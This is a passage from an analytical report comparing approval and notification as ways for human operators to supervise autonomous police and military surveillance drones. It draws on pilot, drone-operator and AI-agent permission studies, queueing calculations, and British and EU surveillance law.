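Mitchell and colleagues also measured why drones waited. Most of the waiting time, 63% in the calm session and 72% in the busy one, occurred because the operator had not realised that the drone needed anything. Drones also waited while the operator was already dealing with them or was busy with another drone, but waiting behind another drone accounted for only 5% and 11% of the time.

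Longer unnoticed waits were associated with lower scores (correlation −0.89). Part of that correlation was built in, because a missed target lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time. Still, the breakdown of the delay shows that faster controls would have removed only a small part of it. One participant left a drone circling for more than seven minutes while successfully managing other drones.

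Cummings and Mitchell found that when participants could no longer keep up, those who concentrated on fewer drones did better than those who tried to manage all four. Whether a surveillance operator should do the same depends on the arrangement, because a neglected drone gets no new assignments under approval but keeps getting them under notification.

### Pilots who accepted instructions with hidden conflicts

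A study of airline pilots provides better evidence on whether people know what they are consenting to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to spot it, especially when they were short of time.

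An earlier paper from the same research, Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable, but the automatic systems carry it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at spotting implementation conflicts, and worst when the systems did more than expected.

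*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot changes the landing runway, because the restrictions may no longer apply. Pilots do not expect this, so they often do not check for it. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead look at particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works well for checking that the system did what they asked, but not for noticing whether it also did something else.

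Suppose a police pilot receives the message "Send Drone 2 to the station car park: approve?" If the car park is outside the area where the department may fly, a pilot who knows the boundary can see the goal conflict in the message. But the message doesn't show a problem if the car park is allowed and the software plans to fly the drone low over a school with its camera running, then zoom in on faces when it arrives. The pilot checks the destination, agrees with it and approves. The department then has a record of human approval, although nobody knew what route the drone would take or how it would use its camera.

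A message could list these side effects, but people may still miss them. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Training people to be suspicious of software may not help much either. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind this research, found that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were more likely to miss conflicts, but so were pilots who had little trust in the automatic systems. Perhaps the latter used these systems less and so were worse at predicting them. According to Olson, pilots missed conflicts because they could not form good expectations of what the system would do and because it gave them poor feedback.

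The pilots were experienced, and each of the eight descents contained a conflict. An operator whose software is right 95% of the time has less reason to look for problems. The pilots had more to do than an operator who only approves assignments, but probably no more than one who is also flying a drone and answering the radio.

### Accepting too readily and losing track

Researchers usually describe a different failure for each arrangement. People who approve a machine's suggestions are prone to automation bias, which means accepting them without checking them against other evidence. People who monitor a system that acts by itself lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, and then miss the one case in which they should intervene. Olson reports roughly this second effect from cockpit automation, with pilots now making fewer wrong control movements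 but more often failing to act when they should.

The drone experiment does not fit the usual description. The veto-window group were monitors, yet they understood the current situation better than any other group, apparently because they had fewer tasks and more time to look at the map. They were no better at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues attributed the group's mistaken attacks to automation bias, the failure normally associated with approvers.

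The evidence about their situation awareness is weaker than it looks. The researchers questioned participants during the sessions but discarded the scores because they did not match an observer's ratings. Those ratings depended partly on missed targets and unnoticed waits, so they measured performance as well as understanding. The group also had less spare attention than one might suppose, since its members took as long on average as the manual group to answer commanders' questions.

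Members of this group readily changed the drones' routes, a task the experimenters had assigned them, but were reluctant to interfere with arming and firing, which they seemed to regard as the software's job. If surveillance operators think the same way, a department that tells its pilots "the software picks the destination and you fly the drone" should expect them to catch flying errors but miss bad destinations. A cancel button would not change that unless judging the destination was clearly part of the pilot's job.

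The pilots who consented to bad instructions had trouble predicting the results. An approver has to predict what an assignment will lead to before it begins, using a message and perhaps a map. An operator who is notified can also watch what the drone is doing, so notification is better for catching some mistakes. The message "Follow suspect, male, dark jacket" looks the same whether or not the software has picked the right man, but the video may show at once that the drone is following a teenager with a skateboard.

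So, unlike in the invented figures, a notified operator is sometimes at least as likely to cancel a wrong assignment as an approver is to reject it. If a mistake is visible only once the camera is looking, the operator may catch more mistakes under notification, but each one will already have done some harm. If the mistake is visible beforehand, such as a destination outside the permitted area, approval works better because somebody has to read the message. For serious assignments, a department could require both approval at the start and a second check after a minute of video.

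### Notices with explanations from several drones

Designers often propose that drones explain their actions to help operators. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recordings of simulated search missions, each about 90 seconds long. Four drones appeared on a map beside their video feeds. When a drone changed its behaviour, a notice explained why, for example that it was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist.

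The researchers recruited 78 people online, who watched one video each, and seven people with experience of drones, who watched all five. In some videos, a drone reported something that was not there. The online participants' results were as follows:

| What the drones reported | Correct answers about the mission | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|
| A person who was not there | 23% | 66 |
| Real mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
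| A real person and false mist, with brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| A real person and false mist, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| A real mechanical failure and a real change of route | 49% | 74 |

Participants' workload was higher in every video with two events than in either video with one. It was highest when they had to look back and forth between the map and the video feeds to judge whether a report was true. Participants most often complained that things happened too fast. When one drone reported something, more than 80% of participants looked at its video feed or mentioned wanting to. When two drones reported something at about the same time and one report was false, only about 20% said they had looked at both feeds.

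Detailed explanations did not help. Of the participants who saw brief explanations, 64% noticed both events and understood how the drones had responded, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. The difference is suggestive at best, because the 78 participants were spread over five videos, about 16 per video, and 16 percentage points in a group that size is two or three people.

The results for the false report of a person are more worrying. Participants found this video the least demanding of the five but got the most answers wrong. Most had looked at the drone's footage or wanted to, but many found it hard to recognise objects in it. Five of the seven people with drone experience also accepted that somebody was there. Monitoring operators for signs of strain would not have revealed the problem, because believing the false report took little effort.

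Every video included an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether people would have been more sceptical without one. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang may still be right in concluding that the explanations made automation bias worse. Participants also watched recordings and could not cancel anything. An operator responsible for a live mission might look more carefully, or might have even less time to look.

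### How often people stop AI agents

Programmers supervise software agents in ways that resemble both approval and notification. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. By default it asks permission before running a command or changing a file, but users can let it act without asking and interrupt if they see something wrong.

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

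The 93% acceptance rate does not show how many bad requests users let through. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are bad and users refuse 70. The acceptance rate is 93% whether those 70 include 45 of the bad requests, so that users catch 90% of them, or only five, so that users catch 10% and refuse 65 good requests. Similarly, if a police department published how many drone flights its pilots approve, the public would still not know how well the pilots judge which flights to approve.

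As users gain experience with an AI agent, many move away from approving each action, but they also interrupt more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%.

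The higher interruption rate among experienced users is encouraging for notification, because it shows that people who stop approving every action do not necessarily stop supervising. But it does not prove that they catch more mistakes. They may interrupt to add an instruction or because they have changed their mind, and they may take on more ambitious work, which gives them more to correct.

The comparison with cameras is strongest when requests are frequent and nearly all harmless. An operator who had to approve every camera movement would probably tire of reading the requests, as programmers do, but a police pilot who approved only launches might not.

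The comparison with programmers is weaker in other respects. A programmer knows what they asked for, can often restore an earlier version of a file, and usually suffers personally if the agent deletes something important. A surveillance operator often has less information about the situation than the software does, cannot undo what a camera has shown, and loses nothing when the software follows a stranger. But an operator on duty also has training and a supervisor, which most programmers approving requests do not. Some of these differences make operators more likely to catch mistakes and others make them less likely, so the 93% figure is not a reliable forecast for control rooms.

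### What helps operators catch more

The largest improvement in these experiments came from a simple alert. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced military drone operators supervise a growing number of simulated drones with a series of improved displays. At first, the operators took three minutes on average to notice that a drone had left its planned route. Once the display included an alert, they took five seconds. The same five people tried every version, and the display changed in other ways too, but practice could hardly explain so large a drop, since earlier versions had not shortened the time at all.

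Such an alert relies on things software can measure, as do fixed limits on area or on time over one spot. A drone that flies exactly as planned to the wrong address would not set it off.

Having fewer video feeds to watch also helps. When Porat and colleagues asked ten experienced operators to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven gave up before the end. In a later experiment with better tools, single operators coped with three drones but missed 3% of the vehicles leaving the building, compared with 1% for a team of three. However, 25% of the team's reports were of vehicles already reported, compared with 8% for single operators. With four drones, some operators working alone watched only three or fewer. American regulators typically let one police pilot fly no more than about four.

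Consistency between related tasks may also matter. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun and others in which software helped assign sensor tasks to drones and then plan their routes. People did better when both steps had the same level of automation, apparently because they were less likely to lose track of which decisions were theirs. This counts against standing rules that mix approval and notification across closely related decisions. A department might do better to require approval for everything that involves following a person than to set rules separately for launching, zooming and changing route.

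In principle, showing how uncertain the software is should help people catch its mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell blame some of the poor decisions in their experiment on a display that left out uncertainty, but they did not test one that included it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed their notices to give details only when the software's confidence was low. But in one of their videos, the software had high confidence in a false report of mist, so participants received only a brief notice about it. Only two of the seven experienced participants spotted the mistake.

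Warnings about doubtful assignments also bring false alarms, and McCarley and Wickens point out that there will probably be many when misses do serious harm and real problems are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 assignments are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It raises 67 warnings, of which 18 are justified. An operator who finds that almost three in four warnings are false may start to ignore them. But checking 67 assignments to find 18 mistakes is far easier than checking all 1,000, so the warnings are worth having if operators know beforehand how often to expect a false one.

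A message could also show the alternative the software rejected. The police pilot would see "Drone 2 to the fence, 4 minutes. Rejected: Drone 1, 2 minutes, because the van would go unwatched." This addresses the pilots' difficulty in predicting what an automatic system would do. But neither Mitchell's nor Agrawal's team tested it, and the results with detailed explanations are a reason to keep it to one line. Showing the rejected alternative might also make the software's choice look better considered than it was, and so easier to accept.

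A department might already plant known errors to detect drift. These tests also show how many real errors operators miss, but a few tests are not enough. If a pilot rejects seven of ten planted errors, the pilot's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If the pilot rejects 35 of 50, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%. A pilot who faces one planted error a week would need about a year to reach 50, so a department would learn sooner by pooling the results of all its pilots.

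The tests should include correct assignments that look odd, since a pilot who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also include several kinds of mistake. Planting only wrong addresses would show only whether pilots read the address. The airline pilots most often missed unexpected additions, so some planted flights should have the right address but include something extra, such as a route over a school or a camera that zooms in on faces.

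## How much time approval costs

A pilot takes longer to answer a request if they read it carefully enough to notice a route over a school than if they check only the address. The drone stays in its dock until the pilot answers, and later requests have to wait too. This delay matters more when the pilot gets many requests or the scene is changing quickly.

### Noticing, waiting and deciding

The delay includes the time the operator takes to notice the request, finish dealing with earlier ones, and then decide. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) divides the time robots spend waiting for people in much the same way. The click itself takes almost no time. In one of the experiments below, an operator whose job was to accept every plan usually responded in less than half a second.

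Noticing a request can be the slowest part of approving it. In the MIT experiment with four armed drones, most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed anything. Control rooms are full of lights and sounds, so an alert may work better through another sense. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated car or drone, using screens, a vibrating vest, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload did not rise. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car. But they watched only one vehicle at a time, and their ratings don't show how many seconds a vest would save.

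### One operator and a line of requests

Suppose one operator has to approve every assignment. Requests arrive at random, and each check takes 60 seconds on average, so the operator could finish 60 an hour by working without a break. If λ requests arrive per hour, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a request and its answer, in hours:

1 / (60 − λ)

At 20 requests an hour, the answer takes 1/40 of an hour, or 90 seconds.

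| Requests per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in line | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes | 12 minutes |

The time doubles between 40 and 50 requests an hour, and again between 50 and 55, because the operator has less spare time to clear a backlog. Suppose the operator leaves the desk for ten minutes. At 20 requests an hour, about three pile up, and the operator can clear them in five minutes. At 50 an hour, about eight pile up, and clearing them takes 50 minutes because the operator can finish only ten more requests an hour than arrive. A few slow checks or a sudden cluster of requests has the same effect as a break.

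Most police drones reach a scene within one to three minutes of launch. For a two-minute flight, requiring approval raises the average arrival time from two minutes to three and a half when there are 20 requests an hour, and to eight minutes when there are 50.

Launching the drone immediately and requiring approval only for filming would avoid much of this delay, because the operator could decide during the flight. On average, filming would start 24 seconds late at 20 requests an hour, about a minute and a half late at 40, and more than four minutes late at 50. At 50, the operator would usually still be working through earlier requests when the drone arrived.

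Police launches alone would not produce such rates. Even in Las Vegas, with roughly one flight an hour, a request would wait in line for about one second on average, so approval would delay each launch by little more than the time the operator takes to notice and check the request. But the 240 requests an hour from two busy cameras would be four times what the operator could handle, and the line would grow throughout the shift.

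### A 30-second veto window

Suppose the same operator instead has 30 seconds to refuse each assignment before it starts. An assignment whose window has expired stays in line, so the operator still reviews it later and can cancel it. The share of assignments that the operator finishes checking within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−(60 − λ)*t*)

At 20 requests an hour, a 30-second veto window lets the operator finish checking about 28% of assignments before they start. This falls to 15% at 40 requests an hour and 8% at 50. For the other assignments, the window is effectively notification with a 30-second delay. This may be a bad compromise for a camera that turns in a second, because every look starts half a minute late but the operator can check only a minority of them in time to refuse.

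A longer window lets the operator check more assignments in time, but to reach 90% it would have to last about three and a half minutes at 20 requests an hour and seven minutes at 40.

The operator could instead drop each assignment as soon as its window expired. The share checked in time would rise to about 37% at 20 an hour and 35% at 40, because the operator would no longer spend time on assignments that had already started. But nobody would review the rest, and a drone could follow the wrong person until someone noticed by chance.

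A drone's flight time gives the operator longer to check an assignment before filming starts. With a two-minute flight, no veto window and 20 requests an hour, the operator would finish checking 74% of assignments before the drone arrived. At 40 requests an hour, the figure would fall to 49%. Adding a 30-second veto window would raise these figures to 81% and 57%. A department would get more assignments checked in time by reducing the number of requests than by adding the window.

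### What real control rooms change

The calculations assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the operator notices each one at once, takes them in order, never tires and has no other work. They also assume that many checks are short and a few are very long. If every check instead took exactly 60 seconds, the average time to an answer at 50 requests an hour would fall from 6 minutes to 3.5, but the operator would never finish a check within a 30-second veto window.

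Emergencies cluster, which makes delays worse. If a riot or a storm produces ten requests at once, the operator answers the last one after about ten minutes, even on an otherwise quiet day. Operators also have radios to answer and video to watch. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which operators' performance could drop significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, approvals alone would keep the operator busy 70% of the time at 42 requests an hour, when requests would still be answered in an average of only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. An operator may therefore start making worse decisions before the queue looks alarming.

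At 50 requests an hour, adding a second operator who takes requests from the same queue would cut the average time to an answer from six minutes to 73 seconds, because requests would rarely be waiting while both operators were busy. If ten of the 40 requests in an hour are urgent, taking those first cuts their average time to an answer from three minutes to 1 minute 48 seconds, but adds an average of 24 seconds for the other 30.

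Operators can also check faster, at some cost in accuracy. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, model an operator who examines evidence from a drone and decides whether something is wrong. The operator gathers noisy evidence over time and then chooses the answer it favours. For an operator with no initial leaning either way, the chance of being right after *t* seconds is

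Φ(*k*√*t*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* is larger when the evidence is clearer. At zero seconds the operator is guessing, with a 50% chance of being right. If a 60-second check is right 90% of the time, a 30-second check is right about 82% of the time. At 50 requests an hour, halving the average check would cut the average time to an answer from six minutes to 51 seconds. That may well be worth eight percentage points of accuracy for a camera at a gate, but probably not for a drone about to follow someone home.

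Srivastava and colleagues propose software that advises the operator how long to spend on each decision. Each extra second improves the current decision but slightly reduces the value of every task waiting behind it, so the best length for a check generally falls as the line grows. This is sensible when the waiting tasks matter about as much as the current one. If most of them are routine camera movements, it would be better to take them out of the line than to hurry a serious decision. In the earlier example, if 30 of the 40 requests no longer needed a check, the operator could spend an average of 72 seconds on each of the other ten.

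### Prompting people to review new plans

Assignments wait in a queue for approval, and frequent requests also take the operator's time away from other work. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an MIT experiment that tested this effect by varying how often software prompted people to review a new schedule. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them an armed drone, that searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. A green button and a sound announced a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The participant could accept the plan, reject it or try to change it.

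In this arrangement, a person approved only the list of tasks. The vehicles then divided the tasks among themselves and could swap them without further approval. While a new plan waited for approval, they continued with the old one, so a slow response did not leave them idle.

Frequent replanning nevertheless gave people more work and led to worse results. At one prompt every 30 seconds, a participant would have had to consider 120 plans an hour while also identifying targets and answering messages. People who ignored the software's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also did badly. Those with negative attitudes towards drones tended to do worse, while people who played video games tended to work with the software more and do better. These are only associations, and the gamers may have been better at the task because it resembled a game.

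Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial for setting the interval between prompts. They could choose anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with the dial initially at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People changed the setting in 62% of sessions but tended to stay near where it started. The median final setting was still 30 seconds when the dial started there, but many people shortened the interval when it started at 120, possibly because they were bored.

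Participants found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in the sessions that started with prompts at 30-second intervals, but the initial setting had no significant effect on how busy they were or how often they reviewed plans on average. The interruptions themselves may have hurt performance, even when people ignored them. Each session also used a different scenario, though the researchers considered the scenarios similarly difficult. A control room has reason to choose its default interval carefully, because many operators will leave it roughly where it is.

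### What people added to an automated planner

Cummings, How and colleagues asked whether people improved on the planner enough to justify involving them. They used the same simulation and three intervals as the 2010 study, and apparently the same participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Only nine of the 31 participants had consistently followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. The researchers compared those nine with one operator who accepted every plan immediately and never added a search. That operator's results show roughly what the planner achieved by itself.

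| Task | Result when people guided the planner |
|---|---|
| Searching | Up to 30% more area covered with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Finding targets | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Destroying hostile targets | No significant difference |

The 50% in the paper's abstract therefore refers to finding targets at the most favourable interval. People did not do significantly worse at any of the four tasks, but they added nothing to tracking, which depends on fast and precise calculation. The planner already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time.

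The nine people changed about 30% of the plans. They could also send vehicles to places where they thought targets might be hiding, while the planner could look only a few steps ahead. The accepting operator responded almost instantly, but the nine still found more targets, even with their thinking time included.

This is good evidence that a person's knowledge can be worth some delay, but it doesn't show what a typical operator would add, because the researchers chose the nine for having done significantly better than the other 22. It also doesn't show that the vehicles needed to wait for approval. Much of the gain may have come from the searches people added, and an operator who was notified instead of asked for approval could add those too. An operator with only "approve" and "reject" buttons couldn't have suggested a better place to look.

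### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots one person can control effectively the "fan-out". A common estimate uses two quantities that Crandall and Cummings define. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand a robot's situation, decide what it should do and tell it. Neglect time is how long the robot can then work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The estimate is

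1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work alone for five minutes. In those five minutes the operator can attend to ten others, so one operator can handle 11 drones, a fan-out of 11. If each drone works alone for only two minutes before it needs approval for a new assignment, the fan-out falls to five. Later versions of the formula add waiting time to interaction time. If each drone also waits 30 seconds for the operator's attention, the fan-out falls to three.

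Drone makers want to raise fan-out, the number of drones one operator can keep working. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, argues that more reliable and autonomous aircraft could let police expand their programmes without adding an operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). But a drone can follow the wrong person without needing an operator's help, so a high fan-out may mean only that the software rarely requests input.

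The most optimistic recent result comes from delivery drones. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated flights around Dallas in two one-hour sessions. The target was 25 to 30 drones in the air in the first session and 80 to 100 in the second. In both, the pilots had to watch for nearby aircraft and respond to bad weather. Their workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range, and their situation awareness was good or very good.

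Adams and colleagues go too far in concluding that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. Only about six pilots took part in the busier session, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All of them flew the larger fleet second, after they had practised. Wing also helped design the study and has an interest in the answer. The results are still useful evidence that a pilot can supervise dozens of drones when the software handles nearly everything and each drone has a simple, separate job. But the pilots did not have to judge whether each drone was going to the right place or what it should film.

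The field studies that *GURU* cites suggest the opposite, because one person supervising 100 robots was repeatedly overloaded. The results may differ because the machines required different things of the person. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)*, a contractor's summary of a 2025 meeting, reports research in which communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. Approval requests are also communication, so a pilot with four drones that request approval for everything could be busier than one with 40 that seldom request it.

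Nobody has yet settled the question with real surveillance flights. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a university review for the FAA, covered about 100 papers on people supervising several drones. Many concerned surveillance or searching for targets, with between two and 20 vehicles. None was a field study of vehicles flying realistic missions. Most of the simulations did not model aircraft control realistically, and most participants had no piloting experience. Regulators who limit police pilots to about four drones are being cautious, with little direct evidence for or against that limit.

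### When a late look is still useful

Notification gets a sensor moving sooner, but how much that is worth depends on how quickly the observation loses its value. If the value halves every *h* minutes and the average time to an answer is *W* minutes, the average share of the value that remains after waiting for approval is

1 / (1 + 0.69 *W* / *h*)

The half-lives below are invented, and the delays come from the queue.

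| What the drone is to observe | Value halves every | Value left at 20 requests per hour | At 40 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person running away | 1 minute | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| A van stopped outside a base | 10 minutes | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| A flooded road | 1 hour | 98% | 97% | 94% |

The delay from waiting for approval matters a great deal for the runner and hardly at all for the road. Even for the van, the delay can be minor if the operator isn't too busy. Speed is therefore a reasonable argument for notification with some observations, but not with all of them.

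Delaying the same assignment also causes a greater loss on a busy night. The rule for deciding when to ask used a fixed number for the loss from delaying a right assignment, but here the loss grows with every other request in the line. A department that requires approval for many harmless camera movements lengthens the wait for the few assignments that need approval. It may then conclude that approval is too slow in general, when the real problem is that it requires approval for too many harmless movements.

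### When a wrong diversion costs more time than a check

Notification can also waste time by sending a drone to the wrong place, though the loss may be small if the drone was idle. Suppose it leaves its dock for a false alarm, and the operator takes one minute to recognise the mistake and recall it. At that moment a real call comes from the opposite direction, two minutes from the dock. The drone needs one minute to return to the dock and two more to reach the caller. Under approval, it would still be in the dock, but the operator would spend a minute checking the new call before the two-minute flight, so the drone would also take three minutes to arrive.

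Notification does worse if the operator is slow to cancel. If a wasted flight leaves the drone recharging for 30 minutes, the drone is unavailable for 20 times as long as a 90-second check would take. This matters most in a small town with only one drone.

The loss can be greatest when the drone is already doing something useful. Suppose it is following a stolen car at 50 kilometres an hour when the software diverts it to a false alarm. The operator cancels after a minute, and the drone takes another minute to return. By then the car is about 1.7 kilometres further on and may have turned off several times. A one-minute check before the diversion would have delayed the response to the alarm by a minute but kept the car in view.

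The accepting operator in Cummings, How and colleagues' experiment provides a little evidence that acting on every new plan can be counterproductive. The vehicles covered more ground when the intervals between plans were longer, probably because new tasks interrupted their searching less often, but the overall effect of the interval was not statistically significant. Still, a drone that is already watching something keeps watching it while it waits for approval to leave, so the delay only affects surveillance of the new location.

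## What surveillance law requires before a camera is pointed at someone

A drone that flies to the wrong place can return to its dock within minutes, but the effects on anyone it filmed may last much longer. Some surveillance also requires legal permission that no operator can give.

### Harms that outlast the look

Someone sunbathing in a garden may feel exposed when a drone hovers overhead, go indoors, and come back out when it leaves. A quick cancellation shortens this kind of harm, but at least four other kinds may continue afterward.

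Police are less likely to overlook a deadline for deleting footage if the law sets it. In 2020, Baltimore police used planes to photograph about 90% of the city by day, and their commissioner told the city's spending board that they would delete unanalysed images after 45 days. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a ruling on the programme by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarises an outside audit. For the first three months the programme kept every image, partly because officers were unfamiliar with it. After that it still kept most of them, because a single relevant police request about a day meant that all of that day's images were kept. In Minnesota, the law requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it belongs to an active investigation, as Karp (2026) reports in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big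 Brother?*.

Once an officer has identified someone from footage, deleting the footage doesn't remove the name from the officer's memory or from a report. Police may also be able to identify people without seeing their faces. The people who sued Baltimore submitted a study of 1.5 million phone users, in which four random points from each user's location history were enough to identify 95% of users.

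A mistaken observation can also change what police do next. If software mistakes a phone for a gun and the operator passes this on, officers may arrive with their weapons drawn. The operator has to radio a correction before the officers act on the mistake, because turning the camera away won't correct what they've been told.

Finally, people may avoid places where they expect to be watched, as Stanley argued about protests, and cancelling one flight does not change that expectation. Secret flights make people avoid places only once people learn of them. EFF describes leaked footage from San Francisco police drones that shows innocent people being watched for minutes without realising it. The leak gave everyone in the city a reason to change their habits.

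An estimate of the harm from a wrong assignment should therefore include both the seconds of filming before it is cancelled and what the department keeps and does afterwards.

### Why an operator's approval is not a legal authorisation

A legal authorisation determines whether the police may carry out surveillance at all. The officer or judge who grants it has to apply a legal test and can limit how long the surveillance lasts and whom it covers. An operator who approves an assignment decides which drone to send, where and when, but that approval can't make an unlawful flight lawful.

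Baltimore's programme had a good deal of human control. The planes photographed everyone automatically, but analysts were to trace people's movements only when officers asked, and only for murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Live tracking required an emergency and a written request from the police commissioner. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless held that using the images was a search and was unconstitutional without a warrant. A commissioner's signature is a much stricter check than a pilot's click, but the commissioner is still part of the police force that wants the images.

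Many drone flights need no legal authorisation. Britain, the European Union and the United States draw the line in very different places.

### Britain: planned covert surveillance

Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* provides for the authorisation of "directed surveillance". To fall into this category, surveillance has to meet four conditions:

- It is covert, meaning that those responsible carry it out in a way calculated to keep the people they watch from knowing that it is or may be happening.
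- It serves a specific investigation or operation.
- It is likely to obtain private information about someone, whether or not that person is the one under investigation. Private information includes anything about a person's private or family life.
- It is not an immediate response to events whose nature makes it impracticable to seek authorisation.

A designated senior officer may authorise directed surveillance only if they believe it is proportionate and necessary for a purpose listed in the Act, such as preventing crime. Covert surveillance of what happens in a home or private vehicle can count as "intrusive", which needs higher-level permission. Surveillance by a drone outside a house counts as intrusive only if the drone's pictures are consistently as detailed as those from a camera inside. A 2021 amendment changed the section's rules on informants but not its definitions of surveillance.

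The exemption for immediate responses depends on events, so a situation isn't urgent just because software chooses a target in one second. The exemption also depends on how long an authorisation would take, so a police force whose duty officer could answer within two minutes would find it harder to argue that it had no time to ask. A force would also struggle to rely on the exemption for a standing rule such as "follow anyone who walks away from a robbery", because it foresaw the situation when it wrote the rule.

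This Act requires authorisation for surveillance only if it is covert, which leaves a large gap. A noisy, brightly lit drone whose pilot makes no attempt to hide it could follow someone across town without authorisation under the Act, although data-protection and human-rights law would still apply. If a force set its software to fly drones high enough that nobody would notice them, that setting would be good evidence that the force meant to keep people unaware of the surveillance.

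### The European Union: live identification by the police

The EU's AI Act has a much narrower rule. With a few exceptions, Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. The term covers software that recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police can't avoid the rule by adding a short delay before the comparison.

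The exceptions cover three aims, and the use must be strictly necessary for one of them:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

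Even then, police may use the software only in a country that has passed a law allowing it, and only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, register the system.

Each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, and strictly limited in time, area and the people it covers. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act, limits this exception to situations where getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

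Starting surveillance urgently resembles notification, because it begins before anyone outside the police reviews it. Deleting the data goes further than pressing a cancel button, which usually leaves the footage in storage. But Article 5 sets a deadline only for the request for approval, so a ten-minute flight could be over before the answer arrives. If officers have already stopped the wrong woman in the street, deleting the data won't undo that. The Act does prohibit basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output.

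Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows new bans on software that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent, but no change to the conditions for live identification. The prohibition on live identification has applied since February 2025. According to a European Commission review, the rules for enforcing it applied only from August 2026, and countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities at the time of the review.

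The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software that directs an army base's cameras would usually fall outside the Act, even if the software recognised faces.

### The United States: homes, streets and long records

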